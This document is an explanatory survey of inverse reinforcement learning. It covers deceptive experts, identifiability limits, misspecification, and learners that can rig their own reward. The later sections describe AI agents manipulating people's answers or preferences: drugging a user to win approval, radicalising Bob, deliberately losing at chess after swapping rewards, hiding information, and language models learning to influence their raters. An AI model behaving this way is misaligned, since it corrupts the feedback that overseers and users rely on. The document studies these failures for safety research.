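An agent can also hide its reward without suggesting a false one. One method in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) chooses the actions that leave an observer most uncertain about the goal.

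An expert can mislead a learner even when the learner asks questions. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a leader that learns a follower's payoffs by testing how it responds. The paper's example amounts to dividing a pie of size 1. The leader proposes a split, and the follower either accepts or takes an outside option. If that option is worth 0.1, the leader should offer 0.1 and keep 0.9. But if the follower refuses every offer below 0.99, the leader concludes that the outside option is worth 0.99 and offers that much.

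More test offers would only make the leader surer of the false value, because the follower answers exactly as an honest follower with a better outside option would. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always efficiently compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for it. The follower has to answer consistently, because a leader might notice answers that no set of payoffs could explain.

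Poachers who knew that the rangers were still learning could mislead them by spending the learning period in places they didn't care about. Bergerault and colleagues' guarantee for rangers and poachers doesn't cover this behaviour, because it assumes that the poachers' responses reflect their true reward apart from random mistakes.

A learner can respond by becoming more sceptical. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates buyers who distort their choices to hide what they like, and sellers who learn to reinterpret or ignore those choices. But scepticism can also hurt the learner. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated agents so cautious that they mistook an honest partner for a trickster and lost rewards. In the warehouse, a robot that thinks teaching and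 misleading are equally likely, and rules out performing, can't learn anything about the patch even from an honest teacher.

### Making lies expensive

To tell a teacher from a misleader, the robot needs a situation in which they would act differently, such as a choice that matters to the worker. Suppose the worker makes many trips past the wet patch, and going around it takes a minute longer than walking through it. A worker who considers it a hazard goes around anyway, but a misleader who knows it is harmless wastes a minute on every trip to keep up the pretence. If fooling the robot is worth at most 30 minutes to the misleader, they lose by keeping it up for more than 30 trips.

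Fickinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a setting where several people take turns choosing an option for a robot to carry out, and receive the reward from each choice. The robot then makes one choice for everyone. Suppose your favourite option is worth 0.6 to you and your second favourite 0.4. Each dishonest choice loses you at least 0.2, and the robot's final choice can't be worth more than 0.6 to you, so you can't gain by lying more than three times. If the robot treats your most frequent choice as your favourite, you would have to lie at least half the time to mislead it, so you can't gain by lying when there are more than six turns.

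The number of turns needed depends on how long the robot will act on what it learns. If it makes 1,000 choices afterwards instead of one, then by the same reasoning it needs more than 6,000 turns. With three people, three options and one turn each, choosing with real consequences is only a little better than announcing a preference, because it removes the opportunity to manipulate the result for just one-ninth of the possible preferences.

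Knowing everyone's favourite may also not be enough to find the best option for the group, since two people might slightly prefer something that a third hates. Fickinger and colleagues therefore program the robot not to carry out a choice that the same person has made before, which gives people a reason to reveal their second and third favourites honestly. With M options, the best possible total utility is then at most of order √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, even in the worst case.

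These methods all assume that the expert loses something by lying and that the learner can put an upper limit on what the expert would gain. A worker paid by the hour may not mind a longer walk, and one who expects the robot to replace them may have far more than 30 minutes at stake. The deceptive policies that Kim and colleagues tested lost at most 2 per cent of their reward, a loss that many deceptive experts would gladly accept.

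The learner also has to know how much the expert gives up with each choice, which depends on the reward it is trying to infer. It can use losses in known units, such as money or time, as Amin, Jiang and Singh did with task rewards. But it must then assume it knows how much the expert cares about money or time, and a misleading expert can lie about that too.

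## Can questions separate what the expert wants from how well it acts?

An honest expert can also mislead a learner by being bad at getting what it wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would conclude the student underestimated the work. But a learner that treats every mistake as random noise can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

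To separate what the expert wants from how well it acts, the learner needs to know how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Researchers call this process the expert's planner. It includes the expert's reliability, its biases and any false beliefs it acts on. The learner sees only the resulting policy, so it has to infer both the reward and the planner from the same observations.

### Two incentives for two unknowns

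In the simplest case, the planner is Boltzmann-rational and the only thing unknown about it is β. Suppose an expert can accept or decline an option that is worth θ to it, and the learner can add a known payment R for accepting. The log-odds of accepting (the logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of declining) are then

$$\beta(\theta + R).$$

| Payment R | Chance of accepting if β = 2, θ = 0.5 | Chance of accepting if β = 1, θ = 1 |
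|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% |
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 95% | 88% |

If one expert cares half as much about an option as another but is twice as reliable, the two behave identically when there is no payment, but paying them to choose the option reveals the difference. Let R be the payment, β the expert's reliability and θ how much it cares about the option. If the log-odds of choosing the option are 1 at R = 0 and 3 at R = 1, then β must be 2, the amount by which the log-odds rose, and θ must be ½, since βθ = 1 when there is no payment.

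Some payments are more informative than others. To get from even odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the right expert, the learner needs about 25 choices on average when it charges a fee of 1, but between 70 and 100 when it pays 1. The fee works better because it makes the decision closer.

As with task rewards, this works only if the expert values the payment in the stated units. If the expert with β = 2 and θ = 0.5 gave the payment half weight, its log-odds would be 1 + R, the same as those of an expert with β = 1 and θ = 1 that gave the payment full weight, as the learner assumes.

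Economists face the same problem when they study choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can't infer the discount factor, the reward and the person's beliefs together from a policy without further restrictions. Treating the reward as known makes the beliefs easier to infer. For a player serving, for example, researchers can assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing.

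### When the planner changes with the question

The payment test also assumes that β stays the same when the payment changes. In reality, people may concentrate harder when more is at stake, or panic. If β can be any function of R, then every value of θ (except those that make θ + R exactly zero) fits the data, because the learner can always set

$$\beta(R) = \frac{\text{observed log-odds at } R}{\theta + R}.$$

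Suppose the log-odds are 1 without the payment and 3 with it. Then θ = 1 fits if β rises from 1 to 1.5, but θ = −0.5 also fits if β rises from −2 to 6. In the second case, the expert dislikes the option, acts against its own interests when unpaid, and becomes very reliable when paid. Further payments can't rule out even this absurd-sounding explanation, because each new payment adds one observation and one new unknown β.

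Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the general version. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

The theorem also covers questions, because a policy specifies what the expert does in every situation, including when it is asked a question. The theorem would still apply if the learner knew how the expert would answer every possible question in every possible environment. Amin and Singh's experiments avoid this problem only because they assume a perfect expert.

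An assistant that treats every reward as possible also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. The possible rewards include the one under which the worst mistake causes the most regret, and the same reward with its sign reversed. Whatever the assistant does, its regrets under these two rewards add up to the regret from that mistake, so at least one of them is at least half that amount.

### Four ways to explain the same walk

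In the three-square corridor, the expert steps right from w and y and stays on x. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give four explanations that fit this policy perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The expert doesn't care what happens |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the expert takes, 0 for the others | The expert wants to do exactly what it does |
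| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the expert takes, 0 for the others | Everything the expert does is a mistake |
| Minimises its total reward | −1 on x, 0 elsewhere | The expert hates x and needs help to stay away |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate because either the planner or the reward only restates the policy. The fourth is a sensible explanation with the signs of both the planner and the reward reversed. It is the most dangerous for an assistant to believe, because the assistant would then work directly against the expert.

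The payment test can rule out the fourth explanation if the planner treats the payment like any other reward. An expert that minimised θ + R would accept less often when paid more. But a planner that seeks payments and minimises all other reward would pass the test.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that the programs for the degenerate explanations are always close to the shortest possible.

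Given any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then convert the policy into one of the degenerate explanations. If these steps take 100 bits of code, the degenerate explanation is at most 100 bits longer than the one it started from, even if that was the shortest. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't seem to help, although Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch that proof.

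But 100 bits can matter a lot, because a typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, a learner could still strongly prefer it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the sensible explanation isn't the shortest, though they present this as a conjecture, not a theorem. An accurate account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to specify the size of each effect. People also disagree about which choices count as irrational, so an explanation must also specify whose standard it uses.

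One objection to the conjecture is that if brains combine goals with a planning process, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might contain exactly those two parts, and the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer. Physicists similarly separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, although they could divide the same history in other ways. The objection is a good one, but it depends on an unproven claim about brains. The shortest description of a brain may not contain anything that its owner would recognise as a goal.

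The objection also doesn't address the reversed explanation, which differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs. These add very few bits, and the choice of programming language can determine which explanation needs them. In a language designed for minimisation, the reversed explanation could be shorter.

The choice between the two explanations matters because an assistant uses the reward to decide what to do. It should help the expert reach x under one explanation and block the way under the other. In physics, by contrast, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out.

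### Assumptions that people already share

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a learner needs some built in, because it can't derive them from observation. They see this as a reason to look for a small set of good assumptions rather than give up on inferring what people want.

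A poker game illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, and her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

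If a learner could show Alice that Bob's hand is weaker than hers, it could infer from a call that she wants the money and from a fold that she wants him to win. This inference assumes that she pursues the same goal before and after seeing the cards, and that she isn't trying to fail at it. Most people would make both assumptions without noticing. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining the procedure Alice uses to decide, since a calculation based on her cards would suggest that she wants money. The learner would then have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is difficult to determine in a human brain.

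### Procrastination and false beliefs

One way to add assumptions is to list the biases that the expert might have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its main bias is hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the value of a reward d days away by a factor of

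$$\frac{1}{1+kd}.$$

With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are a month further away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 once the month has passed.

In one of the paper's examples, a person on the way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and stops there. A naive procrastinator doesn't foresee the temptation, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid it. After the person ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once, the model's probability that they preferred the café was 0.59. A model that didn't account for this bias inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

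The longer route has other explanations. Perhaps the person was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. A learner that can interact could tell them it is closed. Someone avoiding doughnuts would still take the longer route, but someone who wanted noodles would probably change course.

Asking can also reveal procrastination. If a learner offers the choice between the $100 and the $110 both today and a month in advance, and the answer changes, the learner can tell that the person is inconsistent but not which answer to act on. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as the person's preferences, which favours the patient choice. This is a normative assumption, although many people seem to share it. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain the two routes, the participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

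Intervening provably helps with some biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users who interpret evidence through what they already believe. Actions alone can never distinguish a user with a fixed bias from an unbiased user in a different environment. But if the bias depends on the user's current beliefs, a series of interventions with zero reward makes it possible to identify the user's preferences.

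### Learning the bias from data

A list of possible biases can omit the one that explains the expert's behaviour. If a learner attributed the student's lateness to hyperbolic discounting, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues joke that it might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

They therefore tried to learn the planner itself from behaviour in many tasks. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the expert plans the same way in similar tasks, and they favoured simple planners. This still isn't enough, because a planner that minimises a reversed reward also plans the same way in every task. So they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the learner knew the reward in some tasks, used those tasks to learn the planner, and then inferred the reward in the rest. This extends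 the payment test to planners with many unknowns. In the other, the learner knew no rewards but assumed the expert was close to optimal.

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of expert in 14-by-14 grids. The experts included procrastinators, short-sighted planners, and planners that overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent could get by planning with the inferred reward. All the methods used the same kind of neural network as the planner.

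| What the learner assumed | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The expert is optimal | 67% |
| The expert is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| It plans the same way in tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| It is close to optimal | 86% |
| Only that it plans the same way everywhere | 3% |

The last row is what you'd expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a starting point near optimal behaviour, the learner found planners and rewards that fitted the data well but were useless for helping the expert.

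Learning the bias introduced errors because the neural network planned imperfectly. When the expert was optimal, the version with known rewards reached 87 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a learner that used an exact planning algorithm. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. However, the exact planner got less than 9 per cent from two of the noisy experts and averaged 72 per cent over all 12. An exact model is therefore better only if it matches the expert. These were small simulated problems, and a person's biases may differ between tasks where the reward is known and tasks where it is not.

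### When the model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that small errors in the assumed planner can lead to large errors in the reward. Their measure of error is 0 if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the right order, 1 if it ranks them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if it is unrelated to the true reward.

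Skalse and Abate (2022) had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that getting β wrong does no harm by this measure. A wrong β only changes the scale of the reward, but the scale matters once someone adds a payment in known units. If the learner assumes β = 1 for the expert with β = 2 and θ = 0.5, it infers θ = 1 and expects the expert to pay a fee of 0.75 more often than not, when the expert would usually decline.

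A mistake about the discount factor is more dangerous, because even a slight one makes the worst-case error at least 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. To see why, suppose an expert can go straight from A to C, where the task ends, for a reward of 1, or go through B for a reward of 0.5 on the first step and nothing on the second. The expert's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner thinks it is 0.89.

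The learner might settle on a different reward for the detour, −88.5 for the first step and 100 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.89, the detour is worth −88.5 + 89 = 0.5, so this reward fits the expert's behaviour just as well. An assistant using the correct factor of 0.9 would value the detour at 1.5 and choose it. The change in reward is a form of potential shaping, whose effects cancel only if the discount factor is exactly right.

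Unknown dynamics can cause the same problem. Suppose that on a slippery floor, an attempt to step right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for all three outcomes average 1, and so do rewards of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. A learner that doesn't know the floor is slippery could confuse a liking for stepping right with a dislike of it.

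Small errors in the observed policy can be just as misleading. An expert that slightly likes an option behaves almost like one that slightly dislikes it, so the learner can easily get the sign wrong. This mistake does little harm, since the expert hardly cares. But Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't remove the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

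These are worst-case results. They show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but because a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee, they don't show how often the learner will be badly wrong. In the detour example, the misleading reward had to be about 100 times as large as the real ones. If the learner considered only rewards between −2 and 2, the same kind of error could change the value of the detour by at most about 0.02. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true reward is still among them. In their longer paper, they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of bias caused large errors but more accurate models reduced them.

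### Limiting the size of mistakes without modelling them

A learner may be able to do without a detailed planner if it knows roughly how well each expert performs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, develops this idea for several imperfect experts. Each expert k comes with a number εₖ, the most reward it could be losing compared with the best policy. The learner keeps every reward r for which

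$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d - r\cdot d_k \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every expert } k.$$

Here d lists the share of discounted time a policy spends on each state-action pair, and dₖ is the list for expert k. The rewards must sum to one, so the learner can't satisfy the condition by making them all tiny.

The method makes no assumption about why experts make mistakes. An expert may be noisy, procrastinate or have false beliefs, as long as its total loss stays within the limit. The limits also rule out many of the strange explanations described earlier. An expert that performs well under its true reward will usually perform very badly under the reversed one, so the learner rejects the reversed reward if εₖ is small enough.

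Adding an expert can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new expert spends a share α of its time on combinations that nobody has tried before and the new expert's limit is below α divided by the number of combinations already tried. For example, if the others have tried 100 combinations and the new expert spends 20 per cent of its time on new ones, a limit below 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks. The set may also shrink when this condition is not met.

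The paper gives two guarantees about what the learner can recover, and both assume that the limits are correct. The first applies when some weighted average of the experts' behaviour is close to the ideal. If the differences between the average and ideal time shares add up to 0.1, and the average limit is 0.05, the ideal policy loses at most 0.15 under any remaining reward.

The second guarantee can hold even if no expert, and no average of experts, is nearly optimal. The learner rejects a wrong reward when it would make some expert look worse than that expert's limit allows. For example, if an expert has a limit of 0.2, the learner can reject a reward under which the ideal policy falls 0.05 short of the best possible and the expert falls another 0.17 short of the ideal policy, because the expert's total loss would be 0.22. If the learner can reject every seriously wrong reward using at least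 one expert, only good rewards remain. This requires the experts' mistakes to be varied enough and their limits to be tight.

In the first experiment, simulated experts crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each expert knew how to use only one portal. The table shows how much the ideal policy lost under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | One expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
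| Limits on each expert's loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method hardly improved because it fits the experts' average behaviour, and on average they ignored nearly every portal. In a second experiment, a small language model learned from five experts how to judge sequences of arithmetic steps. Each expert could use only one of five tools. With all five experts, the model ranked the correct sequence above one with at most one error 75 per cent of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

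Part of the advantage may come from extra information. A constant reward always remains possible, so the learner needs another rule to choose a useful reward. It picks the one under which the experts most outperform a baseline policy that it assumes is much worse. Even if the guarantees hold perfectly, the learner recovers only what it could have learned by watching an ideal expert in this environment, so the same ambiguity remains.

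The limits are also hard to obtain. If one is too low, the learner may discard the true reward, and if they are too high, it may keep rewards that lead to bad policies. The paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. But judging the results requires other evidence about what the experts want. A learner could instead measure each expert's losses in tasks with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did to learn biases. But it would have to assume that someone who loses little when playing for points also loses little when pursuing their own goals.

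## Can the learner influence the answer it is given?

So far, the learner has chosen its questions and sometimes the expert's surroundings, but has accepted whatever answer it got. A learner that acts in the world can also push people towards a particular answer, and may gain by doing so. Armstrong and Leike raised this problem in a 2016 workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016), the paper studies an agent that tries to maximise its reward while still learning what the reward is. Some rewards are easier to earn than others, so the agent does better if it learns that it should pursue an easy one.

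Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a formal account. In their model, the value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h).$$

A history h lists everything the learner did and observed, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process assigns to reward R after that history. The learner's actions affect both its score under each reward, R(h), and the probability of each reward, P(R | h), so a learner that maximises V will use both effects to increase V.

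### Which parent to ask

Suppose a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. The child gets a reward of 10 for settling on banking and 1 for settling on medicine, because it is easier to succeed in banking. The child's beliefs about its parents determine whether it can manipulate the outcome.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
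|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

When the parents agree, the question only reveals something that was true before the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, each possible environment μ must come with its own probabilities for the rewards, and the learner's beliefs must follow from its beliefs about μ:

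$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The learner can find out more about μ, but it can't change which reward goes with μ.

When the child knows its parents will give different answers, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother and gets 10 points instead of 1. It would do so even if asking her carried a 1-point penalty whatever the career, since 9 is still more than 1. Yet asking the father would then have scored one point higher by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss under some reassignment of its rewards, and that unriggable processes never do.

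A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the learner expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Two parents with independent answers pass this test, because asking either gives an even mixture of the two careers. But the child still influences the result. Suppose the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will be certain of banking if it asks her and certain of medicine if it asks him, so no fact about the right career existed beforehand. The child just can't predict which way its choice will push the answer.

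### Throwing a game of chess

An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally scores 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it scores only if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the agent has a one-half probability of being rewarded for a white win and a one-half probability of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and deliberately loses. The swap doesn't change the average reward function, because that average doesn't depend on which reward goes with which side.

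Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the other direction, they show that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a larger set of possible environments, with the same probabilities for observations and the same average reward after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

In the equivalent process for the child with independent parents, the true reward is 1½ times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's if both parents would say "banker", and half of each if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees, so the child averages these two rewards, which gives exactly the banker's reward.

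The chess agent has an uninfluenceable equivalent that would also lose the game on purpose. So being uninfluenceable guarantees that the reward depends on facts the learner can't change, but not that these are the right facts.

### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the reward to what the learner would have heard if it had followed a fixed default policy π₀. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward is in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write its own. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, then writing in it achieves nothing. In symbols,

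$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

This turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Armstrong and colleagues tested it in a 4-by-3 grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. Each turn reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent treated the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the right career. The table gives the best policies' scores.

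| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner expects | Ordinary learner really gets | Counterfactual learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers (unknown) | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer (unknown) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If the ordinary learner knows the mother will say "banker", it still walks over to ask her, because its reward changes only when it hears the answer. If it knows both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them and heads for the money, which still counts for half its value until it asks. If the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer, although he contradicts the mother half the time.

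The counterfactual learner's success depends on the default policy. If the default had led to a parent who gave bad advice, the learner would have pursued the wrong career just as efficiently. Outside a grid world, the learner would also have to predict what a person would have said in a situation that never arose. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" beforehand, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

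### Acting on the current estimate

A reader of Armstrong's post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested a simpler solution. Suppose an assistant can give someone heroin or ask them first. If it gives the drug, it will see their ecstasy and conclude that giving is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, they will refuse, and it will conclude that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking has the higher value under either conclusion, but an assistant that plans ahead compares the 5 it would assign to giving if it gave the drug with the 1 it would assign to asking if it asked, so it gives the drug.

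The reader proposed that the assistant choose its action using its current estimate of the reward and update that estimate only after seeing the result. The assistant then no longer gains anything by steering what it learns. If it initially considers the two conclusions equally likely, giving is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 4, so it asks.

Armstrong replied that the current estimate depends on the agent's actions. The proposal removes the agent's incentive to influence people, but its actions can still influence them. If the assistant gave the drug for some other reason, perhaps while exploring, it would still conclude that the person wanted it and act accordingly. Under the proposal, the learner also has no reason to seek information, because it ignores what it will find out, as the example of the two doors showed.

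Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different answer in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). People who work on value learning usually assume that preferences are fixed before the agent acts, and treat what someone says only as evidence about those preferences. A learner that updates on such evidence with Bayes' rule can't expect any action to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. A learner whose model leaves out the effect of its actions on what people say also has no reason to use that effect.

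Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the same discussion, gave a numerical example. The assistant assigns a 40 per cent probability to the person liking heroin. The drug is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. The assistant also assigns an 80 per cent probability to the person reporting their preference correctly, whether or not they are drugged. Giving the drug is worth −1 on average and brings no extra information, so the assistant doesn't give it.

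The assistant can still draw the wrong conclusion. If heroin in fact makes everyone say they like it, an assistant that had once given it by accident would raise its estimate from 40 to 73 per cent, and would then have a reason to give more. Armstrong worried that a wrong model of people could also bring the incentive back. If the assistant assumes that people are perfectly rational, it can explain a drugged person's enthusiasm as a lasting preference that applies only when the person has been drugged. An assistant that predicts this enthusiasm then has a reason to drug the person. The learning process still counts as uninfluenceable because the preference is fixed from the start, but the assistant is wrong about what the person wants.

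### Evidence, reports and preferences

These examples mix several kinds of influence. A learner influences the evidence when it chooses the situation the expert faces, as Amin and Singh's learner does with its gambles. This is legitimate if the expert understands the situation and the learner takes it into account. A learner influences the expert's reports when it pressures the expert into saying yes or hides information that would have led to a no. The expert's preferences stay the same, but the answers no longer reflect them. A learner can also change the expert's preferences, and then even an honest answer describes preferences that the learner brought about.

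### Assistants that hide things

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that the best assistant must sometimes hide information from the person it helps, even when both have exactly the same goal. They count an action as interference if it leaves the person less informed than another action with the same effect on the world.

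Often the assistant has no such reason. In one example, it tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the person does best to run nothing and earns 0, but with a log, they run the experiment only after a success and earn ½ on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows and responds optimally, the assistant never needs to interfere.

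An assistant may need to influence the answer when it knows something the person doesn't. For example, a person may be choosing from a list of software versions when only the assistant knows which ones will work on their system. If the assistant can't tell them, it should remove the versions that won't work. The person then chooses well even if they don't know the assistant does this, though they will be mistaken about what was available. If they do know, they learn more from the short list than from the full one.

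An assistant may also change what the user sees in order to learn the user's preferences. Suppose a user of a computing cluster cares a lot whether a machine has graphics processors, and slightly which brand of ordinary processor it has. Both machines available today have only ordinary processors, so the user's choice would reveal only the slight preference. An assistant that will later schedule many jobs can make one machine appear to have graphics processors, and so find out what the user cares about most. Unlike Amin and Singh's learner, which changed the environment to get an informative choice, this assistant changes only what the user sees. It has no reason to do so if the user can state the preference and the assistant can send messages too. Emmons and colleagues caution, however, that real communication takes effort and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

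The assistant may also withhold information because people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A summary says which is better, while the full manual also says by how much. With the summary, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the gap is 7, but only 73 per cent when it is 1. Their choices have an average value of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual. This result depends entirely on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and someone who was equally accurate whatever the gap would lose nothing by reading the manual.

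Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely each state of the world is, though few users know an assistant's policy that well.

### When the preference itself changes

Armstrong and colleagues could say which learner did better because they had fixed the right answer in advance. If the learner can change what someone wants, there may be no such answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate each exposure at −100, but once he believed the theories, he would sincerely rate it at 100. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment loses 100 at first and gains 100 at every later step, so over three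 or more steps it scores higher by converting him.

If the system judged everything by Bob's initial preferences, and Bob was already a believer when it learned them, it would work to keep him one. Using initial preferences doesn't even prevent unwanted change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he would by then rate each step at −10.

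Carroll and colleagues also consider an objective based on the preferences that people would have developed without the system, which resembles Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual remedy. A system with that objective would still make Derek a poet. The objective also gives a tutor or therapist no credit for helping someone reach better preferences than they would have reached alone. A stricter objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard. Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

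The mathematics can't determine which changes are acceptable, because the same numbers can describe different situations. They could equally describe Bob disliking exercise now and coming to love it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes limiting influence instead of banning it. It measures the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and those expected under a baseline policy. It then caps the shift at each step and in total, though someone still has to choose the caps and the baseline.

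A baseline is hard to define even without an AI system's influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences changed between sessions. Some participants considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them or stopped considering everything in front of them, and a learner should follow the change only if they had worked out what mattered.

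### What trained models do to their judges

The agents in these examples plan ahead, but a system can also come to influence its judges because training reinforces whatever wins approval. Language models trained on ratings are an extreme case of a riggable process, since the rating is itself the reward rather than evidence about a fixed preference. They therefore don't test Christiano's argument, but they do show how easily training can produce systems that influence reports.

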